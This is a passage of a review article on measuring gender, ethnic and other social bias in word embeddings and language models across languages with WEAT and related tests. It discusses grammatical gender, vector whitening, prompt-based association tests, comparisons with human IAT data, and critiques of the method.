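Turkish is convenient for templates because neither *bu* nor *bir* changes with gender in sentences such as *bu Mustafa* ("this is Mustafa") and *bu bir yetkili* ("this is an executive"). In *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models*, Caglidil, Ostendorff and Rehm (2024) translated and adapted English tests by hand to make 37 Turkish tests, replacing American names with Turkish ones. They ran the tests on four BERT models trained only on Turkish, two versions of multilingual BERT, and mT5,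 another multilingual model.

The sentence tests (SEAT) gave more significant results than the word tests, although the word tests tended to give larger effect sizes. SEAT has more items, which would make its results significant more often even if the associations were equally strong.

The Turkish-only models showed gender bias with first names but none with words such as "boys" and "girls", while the multilingual models showed more bias with the group words, even though both kinds of target are supposed to represent the same categories. The Turkish models that ignore capitalization gave many more significant results than those that keep it, and Caglidil and colleagues could not explain why. On a test of whether successful female engineers seem less likeable, the version of multilingual BERT that keeps capitals had effect sizes above 1.0 with a mixed list of names but showed no bias with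 a list of traditional religious names. The version that ignores capitals showed the opposite pattern.

Another test replaced the American racial contrast with Turkish and Kurdish names. Only mT5 linked Turkish names with pleasant words, with an effect size of 0.35. For the other models, nearly all the p-values were close to 1, which the researchers took to mean that there was almost no association. This is probably wrong, because no association would give a p-value near 0.5 in the one-sided test they describe. Values near 1 suggest a reversal, with Kurdish names closer to the pleasant words. The researchers warn that they did not check how often the Kurdish names occur in the training text, so the reversal may come from poor vectors for rare names.

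Caglidil and colleagues themselves doubt that SEAT is a suitable measure, because the results depend so much on the model and the particular words.

### Templates in gendered languages

In a gendered language, a template reveals the gender of the noun. "This is a woman" is *esta es una mujer* in Spanish and "this is a table" is *esta es una mesa*, while "this is a man" is *este es un hombre*. The sentences about the table and the woman share three of their four words. SEAT uses the vector of the whole sentence, so it is likely to place the table closer to the woman than to the man even if Spanish speakers don't associate tables with women. Gender agreement in the training text already affects static embeddings, and the template adds it again during the test.

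How a template sentence reveals a noun's gender depends on the language. Polish has no articles, and *to jest* ("this is") does not change with the noun, so in *to jest fizyka* ("this is physics") only the noun shows gender. A past-tense template would also mark gender on the verb, as in *był* and *była* ("was").

*Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025), a survey of 106 studies, describes similar trouble with tests that compare two sentences differing only in the group they mention. In French, "women talk a lot" and "men talk a lot" can become *les femmes sont bavardes* and *les hommes sont bavards*, where half of the words differ. The French translators used *parlent à tort et à travers* ("talk all over the place") instead, because a verb in the present tense does not agree in gender. Finnish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so English sentences that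 differ only in that pronoun become identical, and translators have to use names or nouns.

Rewording a sentence can remove the gender cues around a noun, but the model may still have learned the noun's gender in training. Xiao and Li therefore tried to find the grammatical gender direction in Spanish and French models and remove it, as others had done with static vectors. They collected almost 6,000 inanimate nouns in each language, half of them masculine, and put each noun into ten neutral templates about something being mentioned, observed or described. Articles that agreed with the noun were useful here because the researchers wanted the clearest possible grammatical signal. They also took sentences from Wikipedia for comparison. They tested multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa, and one BERT-like model for each language.

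They measured how far apart masculine and feminine nouns lay along the line between male and female words, before and after removing the grammatical direction. When they estimated that direction from averages and templates, the gap shrank by 96 to 99 per cent in every model. They then checked 100 pairs of job titles such as *actor* and *actriz*, which should stay apart because they refer to men and women. These pairs kept 76 to 92 per cent of their gap. The loss could be of grammatical information, which the method is meant to remove, or of some of the meaning.

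Xiao and Li conclude that templates give the purest grammatical direction, but the advantage over Wikipedia sentences is small, at most 1.6 percentage points of the nouns' gap. Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six settings on the combined score for nouns and job titles, so either source seems usable. Xiao and Li did not run the science or career tests on the corrected vectors, so their results do not show what WEAT scores for stereotypes would be after the correction. They also note that Spanish and French are closely related and have only two genders, and that languages with a neuter may behave differently.

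### Vectors in a narrow cone

Cosine similarity is easiest to interpret when vectors point in all directions, so that two unrelated words have a cosine near 0. In many language models, the vectors instead point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, and any two words have a high cosine. Ono and colleagues took 2,000 random vectors from each of seven English models. In GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, the mean cosine was 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003.

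The few directions in which vectors vary most distort WEAT results because they dominate cosine similarity even when they are unrelated to the meaning being tested. A high average cosine similarity does not by itself change the effect size d, which depends only on the relative differences between association scores.

Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, the first for how common the word is and the second for how pleasant it is. A pleasant word is (3, 1), an unpleasant word is (−3, −1), a flower is (−3, 1) and an insect is (3, −1). The flower's cosine with the pleasant word is −8/10 = −0.8 and its cosine with the unpleasant word is 0.8, so its association score is −1.6. The insect's score is 1.6. The insect therefore scores as more pleasant than the flower because the insect and the pleasant word are both common.

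Suppose that, across the vocabulary, the standard deviation is 6 for the first number and 0.5 for the second. Dividing each number by its standard deviation turns the pleasant word into (0.5, 2) and the flower into (−0.5, 2). The flower's score becomes about 1.76 and the insect's about −1.76, so the flower correctly scores as more pleasant than the insect.

Ono and colleagues apply a general version of this correction, called ZCA whitening:

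**z** = Σ^(−1/2) (**x** − **μ**)

Here **x** is a word's vector, **μ** is the average vector of a large reference sample, and Σ is the sample's covariance matrix, which measures how much the vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The formula subtracts the average, finds the directions of greatest variation, divides by the standard deviation along each, and rotates the result back, so that the variance is the same in every direction. Of all the transformations that achieve this, ZCA moves the vectors least. They estimated **μ** and Σ once for each model, from up to 100,000 words or sentences, and then ran the ten English WEATs on the original and the corrected vectors.

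The table shows the mean cosine before and after, the correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings for the word pairs in WordSim-353, and the number of tests that gained or lost significance. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, and SimCSE is a method of further training that spreads vectors out.

| Model | Mean cosine | Correlation with human ratings | Tests that changed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
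| GloVe | 0.192 → 0.040 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 1 |
| Word2vec | 0.059 → 0.013 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 3 |
| BERT | 0.821 → 0.002 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 → 0.001 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 → 0.001 | 0.26 → 0.62 | 5 |
| BERT with SimCSE | 0.386 → 0.001 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 4 |
| RoBERTa with SimCSE | 0.475 → 0.001 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 3 |

Twenty-two of the 70 results (31 per cent) changed. Twelve significant associations disappeared and ten new ones emerged. In GPT-2, the score for instruments and weapons went from −0.87 to 1.05, and the score for mathematics and arts went from −0.58 to 0.69. Most of the associations that disappeared were in the race tests. On T3, for example, the GloVe score fell from 0.95 to 0.24.

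The evidence for whitening is strongest in GPT-2. Its original cosines barely agreed with human judgements of similarity, while the whitened ones agree much better and also recover the preference for instruments over weapons. The evidence is mixed in other models. RoBERTa with SimCSE clearly showed that preference before whitening (1.47) but not afterwards (0.15), so an association that disappears under whitening may still have been real. The mean cosine also doesn't predict which results will change, since RoBERTa has one of the highest mean cosines and only one of its tests changed. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, and warn against treating the loss of race associations as evidence that the models are less biased.

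Their models, word lists and reference text were all English. GPT-2's negative scores on harmless tests still suggest an explanation for the reversed flower scores that España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found in multilingual models, but testing it would require whitening those models' vectors. The reference sample would then matter more, because languages may occupy different parts of a multilingual model's space. If so, an average and a covariance estimated from English text would not fit Turkish or Arabic vectors, and each language would need its own sample. In a gendered language, whitening might also weaken the grammatical gender direction if nouns vary a lot along it, but would not remove it.

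### English and Hindi in one encoder

A WEAT-style comparison of English and Hindi gave almost identical scores. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) studied 23,400 short texts that six language models wrote in the voice of Indian workers. They scored each sentence with IndicSBERT, a separate model that turns sentences in English and Indian languages into vectors in a shared space, rather than with the internal vectors of the six models.

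To check that this encoder contains gender associations, they used male and female words as targets. For attributes, they put stereotyped adjectives and verbs into templates such as "This is ___". The effect size was 0.94 in English and 0.93 in Hindi, but these similar values do not necessarily show that the two languages carry equally strong stereotypes.

The Hindi and English scores may match because of the encoder. Multilingual sentence encoders are trained to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, and the researchers translated the Hindi words from the English ones, then had native speakers refine them. Similar vectors give similar scores, even if the stereotype is weaker in text by Hindi speakers. The choice of encoder could also raise both scores, because the team preferred IndicSBERT to another encoder, LaBSE, partly for its clearer separation of male and female language.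 Comparing separately trained Hindi and English models would give better evidence about the languages, although the corpora and training methods would then differ too.

### Asking the model to sort the words

Companies often do not release the internal vectors of their language models, and then WEAT is impossible. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2025, the LLM Word Association Test, which needs only the model's answers. The prompt gives two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family. The model writes one of the names after each word. The score is

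bias = share of Ben's words that are career words + share of Julia's words that are family words − 1

The score is 1 if the model assigns all the career words to Ben and all the family words to Julia, 0 if its choices are unrelated to the stereotype, and −1 if the pattern is reversed. If Ben gets five of the seven career words and Julia gets five of the seven family words, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

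*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a slightly different score, which adds the share of career words that went to Ben to the share of family words that went to Julia, then subtracts 1. The two scores agree when each name gets the same number of words. If Ben gets all seven career words and three of the seven family words, the first score is 0.70 and the second is 0.57. If Ben gets every word, the second is 0 and the first is undefined, because it divides by the number of words Julia got.

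Neither score is comparable with d, WEAT's effect size, because the formula does not include a standard deviation. The method does avoid having to choose a layer, and it avoids the problem of the narrow cone. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues also found that such prompts predict a model's behaviour on tasks better than its embeddings do.

The translation problem remains, however. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, gave the test to GPT-4 in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish, using DeepL to translate the prompts and word lists. Age bias scored above 0.75 in every language and close to 1 in Arabic, and race bias scored above 0.4 in every language. In French, gender and religion bias scored below 0.1. Liang and Mahmoud describe the gender bias as relatively low in one passage and strong in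 another, so their conclusion about gender is unclear.

They list translation errors as a limitation and do not describe any check by native speakers. Prompting also does not rule out the influence of grammatical gender, since a model might assign a feminine noun to Julia because of the noun's gender. The low French gender score could therefore reflect weak stereotypes, poor translations or the genders of the French nouns.

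Other studies used tests written for the language in question. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) had models assign each of ten adjectives, five for a trait and five for its opposite, to one of two writers, one of whom used dialect. The models linked dialect speakers with traits such as being uneducated or careless, more strongly when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples of it.

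*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Straattaal, a Dutch street language with many words from Sranan (a language of Suriname), Moroccan languages and English. The models assigned words such as *doekoe* (money) and their standard Dutch equivalents to names such as Mohamed or Martijn. The team first asked the models to paraphrase Straattaal words, and kept the 75 that the models explained best. This step addresses a weakness of many translated WEATs, where a low score may only mean that the model hardly knows the words.

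All seven models linked Straattaal with the names of people with a migration background. Average scores were 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.80 for GPT-5.1, 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.55 for GPT-5 mini, 0.48 and 0.41 for two sizes of Gemma 3, and 0.05 for Qwen3-30B. Counting only the Straattaal words that a model had paraphrased correctly lowered the scores by 0.08 on average, so misunderstood words do not explain the pattern.

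The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. Naming the language varieties and the ethnic categories raised the score by 0.36 on average. Asking the model to answer as a Straattaal speaker lowered it, and asking it to answer as a non-speaker raised it. Oldenhof and colleagues also limited the models to little or no reasoning before they answered. This can change the result, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found that reasoning lowers the bias in some cases. Comparisons between languages are therefore fair only if they use the same prompt and settings.

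## Do differences between languages match differences between people?

A gap between two languages' WEAT scores can come from grammar, the word lists or the program that made the word vectors. Independent data on the speakers help show whether any of the gap comes from attitudes. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan compared only the signs of their scores with those of Implicit Association Test (IAT) results. A stricter check compares the sizes, to see whether speakers of languages with higher WEAT scores also have stronger associations.

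### Pleasantness ratings

Toney-Wails and Caliskan compare word vectors with human ratings one word at a time. Their method, ValNorm, uses the single-word version of WEAT, with the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from the flower test as attributes. It scores 399 words that college students rated for pleasantness in a 1986 study, then correlates the scores with the ratings. In seven English embeddings, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.88. For six other languages, native speakers verified the translated attribute words, and the ratings came from people who rated words in each language.

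The table gives the correlation for each language. The last column shows how well the English ratings alone predict the other speakers' ratings.

| Language | Words | Vectors and speakers' ratings | English ratings and speakers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 381 | 0.87 | – |
| Chinese | 269 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Portuguese | 381 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Spanish | 381 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| German | 370 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
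| Polish | 375 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Turkish | 379 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

With nearly 400 words per language, the gap between English and Turkish is too large to be chance. The Turkish vectors follow human judgement less closely, so a low Turkish score on another test is weaker evidence about Turkish speakers than the same score in English would be about English speakers. All the correlations may be slightly too high, because Greenwald and colleagues chose their pleasant and unpleasant words from the same 1986 ratings, and any word that is both an attribute and a test word has a cosine of 1 with itself.

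The last column shows that, in every language, ratings by English speakers predict the local ratings better than the local vectors do. This limits what ValNorm can show, because people agree so closely about which words are pleasant that there is hardly any difference between populations for the vectors to reproduce. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, collected ratings of 100,000 words in ten languages and also found that a word and its translation have similar emotional content. Similarly, *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) found that the direction in the vector space that runs from negative to positive is largely the same in English, Polish and French.

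The agreement also holds over time, at least in English. Toney-Wails and Caliskan applied ValNorm to embeddings of text from each decade between 1800 and 1990, and the correlation with the 1986 ratings stayed between 0.75 and 0.82. Since there are no pleasantness ratings from 1800, this shows that the associations in the text were stable, but it is only indirect evidence that people's judgments were.

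A good ValNorm result does not validate a WEAT about men and women. The Polish vectors score 0.79 on ValNorm, yet the Polish science test had the wrong sign because of its feminine nouns. ConceptNet Numberbatch, an English embedding, scores 0.86 even though its makers deliberately reduced its ethnic, religious and gender bias. ValNorm can therefore identify poor vectors, but testing whether WEAT tracks differences between people requires a stereotype that varies between countries.

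### The career stereotype in 25 languages

Lewis and Lupyan (2020) ran that test in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Their human data came from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take IATs. They used the IAT that pairs men with career and women with family, which 657,335 people in 39 countries took between 2005 and 2016. Each country had at least 400 participants, and the median was 1,145.

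On average, people in each of the 39 countries associated men with career. Women showed the association more strongly than men (0.41 against 0.32 on the IAT scale), and older people slightly more strongly than younger ones. Lewis and Lupyan adjusted each person's score for age, sex and task order, then averaged the scores by country. These averages differ very little, with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with about 0.36 between individuals. In a country with only 400 participants, sampling error alone would shift the average by about 0.018, more than half the standard deviation between countries.

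To measure associations in the languages, they replaced the first names in the career test with eight words for each sex, such as "man", "son" and "brother". Native speakers of nearly every language translated these and the sixteen career and family words. Where a career or family word had masculine and feminine forms, they matched each form to the words for that sex, so Spanish *hombre* (man) went with *niños* (boys or children) and *mujer* (woman) with *niñas* (girls). This matching doesn't help with words that have only one form. The usual Spanish words for "career", "management", "corporation" and "office" are all feminine nouns of this kind, and grammatical agreement would bring them closer to the female words.

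They computed effect sizes from two sets of fastText vectors, one trained on film and television subtitles (20 languages) and one on Wikipedia (25 languages). As a preliminary check in English, they compared the gender lean of 4,671 words in the vectors with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine the words are. The correlation was 0.63 for subtitles and 0.59 for Wikipedia.

They then matched each country to its most widely spoken language and correlated the language scores with the countries' IAT scores, people's answers to a direct question about how strongly they associate career and family with each sex, and the percentage of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) graduates who are women. An asterisk marks p below 0.05.

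| Measure taken from the language | Languages | IAT | Direct question | Women among STEM graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family, subtitles | 20 | 0.50* | −0.08 | −0.55* |
| Career and family, Wikipedia | 25 | 0.48* | 0.34 | −0.19 |
| Share of occupations with two gender forms | 25 | 0.57* | 0.11 | −0.35 |
| Gender lean of occupation words, subtitles | 19 | 0.49* | 0.16 | −0.26 |
| Gender lean of occupation words, Wikipedia | 25 | 0.49* | 0.18 | −0.53* |

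(The last column rests on slightly fewer languages, because some countries had no figures.)

Speakers of languages with a higher WEAT score for the career stereotype tend to have a stronger implicit association. Wikipedia articles are often translations, which could make languages look alike, so Lewis and Lupyan repeated the analysis with articles originally written in each language, and the correlation rose to 0.60. None of the language measures was reliably related to what people said when asked directly. People's implicit associations and their direct answers were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.16 between individuals.

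A correlation of 0.5 means the language score accounts for a quarter of the variance between populations. Part of the rest is due to noise in the language scores. The subtitle and Wikipedia scores correlate at only 0.51 with each other, although they are meant to measure the same thing in the same languages. If both are equally noisy, neither should be expected to correlate above about 0.71 with anything else.

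Lewis and Lupyan also made a comparison that avoids translation and grammatical gender. They trained separate embeddings on British and American English and compared them with British and American results on 31 different IATs, on topics such as rich and poor or urban and rural. They registered the analysis in advance. Where the American vectors had the stronger association, American participants tended to have it too. The statistical model they report differs somewhat from the registered one, but both gave the same result. The main weakness is the small British sample, which has 1,522 sessions, or about 49 per test, against 25,523 American ones. Across the 31 tests, the correlation is 0.3, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few points. The published model reaches significance by using the individual sessions.

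### Occupation words and the question of cause

The third to fifth rows of the table come from a second study. Lewis and Lupyan translated 20 occupations into every language and counted how many had different male and female forms, like "waiter" and "waitress". The share of such occupations predicted the IAT score better than either WEAT did. They also measured how far each occupation word leaned towards one sex in the vectors, regardless of which. This is close to measuring the same thing again, since a word like "waitress" is bound to lie near the female words, and the two measures correlate at 0.77 in the Wikipedia vectors. The share of two-form occupations was not reliably related to the WEAT for career and family (0.28 for subtitles and 0.18 for Wikipedia). The share and the WEAT each contributed to predicting the IAT score, and together they accounted for 41 to 45 per cent of the variance.

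Grammatical gender made no detectable difference. Speakers of the 12 languages with masculine and feminine nouns had IAT scores only 0.01 higher than speakers of the other 13, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.03. Because 0.03 is as large as the typical difference between countries, the study could have missed a real effect.

Lewis and Lupyan used structural features because these change slowly. They reasoned that if text only mirrored attitudes, a fixed feature such as the form of the word for "waiter" should not be related to attitudes. The argument is suggestive, but languages with many two-form occupations are mostly European and related to each other, and their speakers are alike in other ways too. For instance, countries with older populations had much stronger implicit associations (a correlation of 0.61), even after adjusting for each participant's own age. The published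 correlations imply that holding the population's median age constant lowers the correlation between WEAT and IAT from about 0.5 to about 0.4. Lewis and Lupyan report that the link remains when they control for national income as well.

They describe the results as consistent with language shaping attitudes, with language reflecting them, and with some other factor influencing both. The title of their earlier conference paper, *Language use shapes cultural norms*, made a stronger claim. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the 2020 article, Lupyan said that the results were correlational but that their persistence under various controls "does suggest a causal influence". They list in the article three kinds of evidence that could settle the matter: data over time to see whether text or attitudes change first, tests of bilingual people in each of their languages, and experiments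 that alter the language people are exposed to. The direction of causation matters less for validating WEAT, since the score would track attitudes either way. A shared cause such as wealth is a bigger problem, because it might raise WEAT scores for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, extended the measurements to 82 languages in Wikipedia and 75 in Common Crawl. She tested gender stereotypes about career and family, mathematics and liberal arts, and science and arts, and compared the results with facts about countries instead of IAT scores. All three stereotypes were stronger in the text of richer and more individualistic countries. Across 63 languages, the three combined had a correlation of 0.54 with national income and 0.67 with an index of individualism.

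Napp interprets this as stronger stereotypes in rich countries, which would fit earlier findings that men and women there differ more in their preferences and choice of occupation. But rich countries also produce more text on the web, and more text makes better vectors. In the Bengali vectors, which Napp assigns to Bangladesh, career words and family words lie about equally close to male and female words, while in the American vectors nearly all of them lie closer to the expected gender. Either a weak stereotype or noisy vectors would produce the Bengali pattern. Napp acknowledges that the volume of text may affect her measure, but her results held when she kept only the largest contributors to Wikipedia or only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This makes it less likely that noise is the whole explanation. Running ValNorm or the flower test in every language would be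 a more direct check.

### Prejudice against women in 45 languages

DeFranza, Mishra and Mishra (2020), in *How language shapes prejudice against women*, found that text in languages with grammatical gender shows more prejudice against women, which is hard to reconcile with Lewis and Lupyan's null result. They used a WEAT with male and female words as targets and pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, on fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia and Common Crawl. Young (2020) reports in *Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders* that male words were closer than female words to the pleasant words in 19 of the 28 gendered languages in Common Crawl, and in none of the 17 genderless ones. The difference held after controls for national measures of gender equality and human development.

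One objection is that the attribute words have grammatical gender too. The lean that Onnis and Lim found in inanimate nouns appears even when languages give the same object different genders, as with the spoon, which is masculine in Italian (*cucchiaio*) and feminine in Spanish (*cuchara*). If a language's unpleasant nouns are more often feminine than its pleasant ones, women will seem closer to unpleasant things whatever the writers think of women.

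Counting the genders shows that this can happen. The pleasant list has 20 nouns, among them "freedom", "peace" and "diamond", and the unpleasant list has 21, among them "poverty", "death" and "prison". The table shows how many words in each list are feminine in ordinary dictionary translations, which may differ by a word or two from those DeFranza and colleagues used. The last column shows how much more strongly male words than female words were associated with the pleasant list over the unpleasant one in their Common Crawl results.

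| Language | Feminine among 20 pleasant nouns | Feminine among 21 unpleasant nouns | Male advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6 | 13 | 0.042 |
| French | 7 | 11 | 0.039 |
| German | 6 | 7 | 0.019 |
| Spanish | 8 | 8 | 0.009 |

The languages with more feminine nouns on the unpleasant side have a larger male advantage. Four languages are weak evidence, and the raw differences in the last column are not strictly comparable between embeddings. Still, grammatical agreement would produce this pattern.

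Adjectives add to the problem. The pleasant list has five ("loyal", "gentle", "honest", "lucky", "happy") and the unpleasant list has two ("ugly", "rotten"). Slavic and Romance dictionaries list adjectives in the masculine, the form used with words for men. German adjectives have no gender ending in their dictionary form, and German is one of the nine gendered languages in which DeFranza and colleagues found no significant effect. Danish and Swedish, whose two noun classes do not separate masculine from feminine, are also among the nine. Dutch is a counterexample, because it has similar noun classes but did show the effect.

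In their further analysis of stereotypes, male words in gendered languages were closer than female words to adjectives of competence, such as "skilful" and "confident", but also to adjectives of warmth, which people traditionally associate with women. Young takes this to mean that gendered languages present men more positively overall. The same explanation fits here too, because masculine dictionary forms would bring male words closer to both sets of adjectives even without a more positive view of men.

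The count of 19 languages also overstates the evidence. Nine of them are Slavic, and related languages inherit many of the same nouns with the same genders. For example, the word for "death" is feminine in Russian, Polish, Czech and Serbian. DeFranza and colleagues controlled for language family but treated Indo-European as a single family, so their control doesn't account for the resemblance among the Slavic languages. A fairer test would use both gender forms of every adjective and equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns on each side, or would first remove the grammatical gender direction from the vectors.

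Gendered languages may still be connected to the position of women. *Gendered Language* (Jakiela and Ozier, 2020) classified more than 4,000 languages without using word vectors, and found that women have less education and take part less in the labour force where gendered languages are common. This is also a correlation across countries, and it doesn't show whether WEAT measures prejudice.

### How good are the human data?

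Lewis and Lupyan's participants were volunteers who found an American website, and 83 per cent of them were in the United States. All of them took the test in English. Participants in Turkey or Indonesia were therefore probably younger, better educated and more fluent in English than most people who write Turkish or Indonesian text. Lewis and Lupyan argue that an English test makes it harder to find an effect of the participants' own language, so the true link may be stronger than the one they measured. But the English test could also exaggerate the link. If the IAT works less well for people who read English slowly, countries with good English would have higher IAT scores, and many of those countries are wealthy European ones whose languages also have high WEAT scores.

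Languages and countries do not match one to one. Lewis and Lupyan studied 39 countries, which have only 26 main languages, and left out Zulu for lack of usable vectors. They used the same English vectors for Americans, Britons and Australians. They used Hindi for India, but note that it may not represent such a multilingual country well. Napp matched each Wikipedia edition to the country whose residents contribute most to it, and found similar results with other ways of matching.

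The IAT has its own critics, who point to its low reliability and its weak relation to behaviour. A person who takes it twice can get quite different scores. Low reliability matters less for averages, because random errors largely cancel over a thousand people. Averaging does not remove systematic errors that members of a group share, or resolve doubts about what the test measures. Lewis and Lupyan regard validity as the more serious concern, particularly since their language scores did not match people's stated views. In their defence, they cite the link between subtitle scores and the share of women among STEM graduates, but that link was much weaker for Wikipedia scores (−0.19) and not significant.

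With so few languages, the correlation can't be estimated precisely, even if the human measure is sound. A correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant with 25 languages and 0.44 with 20, so the reported values of 0.48 and 0.50 are only slightly above the threshold. The confidence interval for the Wikipedia result runs from 0.11 to 0.74, so the relationship could be anywhere from negligible to strong. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are not independent cases.

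Attitudes also change, and the text behind an embedding may span decades. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (2025) reports falling bias in IAT data from 1.4 million people in 33 countries, mostly in the northern hemisphere. Comparisons between languages are therefore safest when the text and the IAT data come from the same years.

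Better human data now exist. *The project implicit international dataset* (Charlesworth, Navon and colleagues, 2022) reports results from more than 2.3 million people in 34 countries, collected between 2009 and 2019 through national websites that offer the tests in local languages. Switzerland, for example, has French and German versions. The samples are still uneven. In a study of 13 of these countries, *Cultural variation in age perceptions and developmental transitions*, the United States supplied 818,624 participants and Belgium 2,262. The average age ranged from 24 in China to 33 in the United Kingdom, and the share of women from 51 per cent in Brazil to 73 per cent in Korea. The data set covers attitudes to race, age, body weight and other topics, as well as the association of men with science, but not the career and family stereotype. Researchers could use it to run a version of Lewis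 and Lupyan's analysis for the science stereotype, where WEAT scores vary most between languages and where grammatical gender distorts them most.

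## How far can a WEAT score be trusted as a measure of bias?

WEAT has problems even in English, and grammatical gender and translated word lists add to them in other languages. According to *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), researchers have no agreed standard of evidence for trusting a measure of bias, and they justify new measures with a mixture of intuition, theory and experiment. WEAT's critics have mostly worked on English, but their objections also give reasons why two languages could score differently even if their speakers had the same attitudes.

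### Attribute words that decide the result

Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst argue in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. They base part of this argument on single-word target sets, for which the effect size d can only be 2 or −2, with the sign depending on the attribute words. They compared "door" with "curtain", two words without gender in English, using three pairs of attribute words.

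| Attribute words (A vs B) | Test statistic | d | What the score implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| masculine vs feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | "Door" is the more male word |
| girlish vs boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | "Door" is the more male word |
| woman vs man | 0.071 | 2.0 | "Door" is the more female word |

With "dog" and "cat" as target words and "womanly" and "manly" as attribute words, the test statistic was only 0.001, but the effect size d was still 2.0. Two target words can be divided in only two ways, so a test that counts the observed division can never give a p-value below 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless report a p-value of 0 and call such results highly significant. Neither d nor the p-value is meaningful with lists this short.

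Their other argument applies to lists of any length. Word2vec and GloVe adjust their vectors until the inner product of two words' vectors reflects how often the words occur together. If a word is equally associated with "he" and "she" in the text, its inner products with the two pronouns are equal. Its cosines with them are equal only if "he" and "she" are equally common, because the cosine also divides by the length of each pronoun's vector, which depends on the pronoun's frequency.

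This shift varies between words, so it does not cancel out of d as a constant shift would. In an invented example, the vector for "he" has length 5, the vector for "she" has length 4, and every target word has length 3. Eight family words each have an inner product of 6 with both pronouns, and eight career words each have an inner product of 3 with both, so no word is more strongly associated with one sex than the other. Each family word has a cosine of 0.40 with "he" and 0.50 with "she", which gives a score of −0.10, while each career word scores 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. The career words therefore score as more male than the family words, and d is 2.

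The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the counts in the text perfectly, which real embeddings do not. Ethayarajh and colleagues also think the problem often goes unnoticed for gender, because most male words have a female counterpart of about the same frequency. That does not hold for pronouns. In the English Wikipedia of 2021, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, and "his" is about 1,700 times as common as "hers". These ratios will differ in other languages. Spanish, Italian and Polish speakers usually leave out subject pronouns, and Spanish *su* means both "his" and "her". A literal translation of the attribute lists can therefore change the relative frequency of male and female words.

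One reply is to use longer lists, such as the minimum of eight words per set that Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan state for their tests. This answers the argument about "door" and "curtain", because with eight words in each target set, d is no longer fixed at 2 or −2 and will seldom exceed 1 by chance. It does not answer the argument about frequency. Averaging reduces errors that differ from word to word, but if most words in one attribute list are more common than those in the other, the errors go in the same direction and averaging does not remove them. The permutation test cannot detect this problem either, because it reshuffles only the target words. A researcher could also still pick the eight attribute words that give the desired answer.

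Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a different measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It needs pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", and for a single pair **x** and **y** it is

RIPA(w) = **w** · (**x** − **y**) / |**x** − **y**|

With several pairs, RIPA replaces the fraction with the direction along which the pairs' differences vary most. Every career and family word in the example would score 0 because its inner products with "he" and "she" are equal. If the vectors reproduce the counts perfectly, RIPA for word2vec is proportional to log(p(w|x) / p(w|y)), which measures how much more likely the word w is to appear near x than near y.

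This let them compare the association in the text with the association in the vectors. In word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, 200 neutral words were no more gendered than in the text (0.119 against 0.125 on average, ignoring direction). The average for 68 stereotyped words rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors, and "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047. Word2vec therefore exaggerates some stereotypes already in the text. If it exaggerates them more in one language than in another, it will cause part of the gap between the languages.

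RIPA would not make comparisons between languages reliable. It has no significance test, because the vectors do not show how many occurrences an association is based on. It does not normalize the target word's vector, so its scale can vary between embeddings. In a gendered language, the direction from *hombre* to *mujer* also includes grammatical gender. RIPA also needs word pairs, and many attribute lists, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, have no natural pairs.

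### Swapping the word lists

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited works on measuring bias. Seven of the works reused lists from earlier research on bias, and six borrowed them from psychology or other social sciences. As an example, Antoniak and Mimno considered whether reviews of romance novels or of history and biography books portray women more negatively. They trained embeddings on each kind of review and measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. All six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews, but the results varied so widely in the history and biography reviews that the answer would depend on the list.

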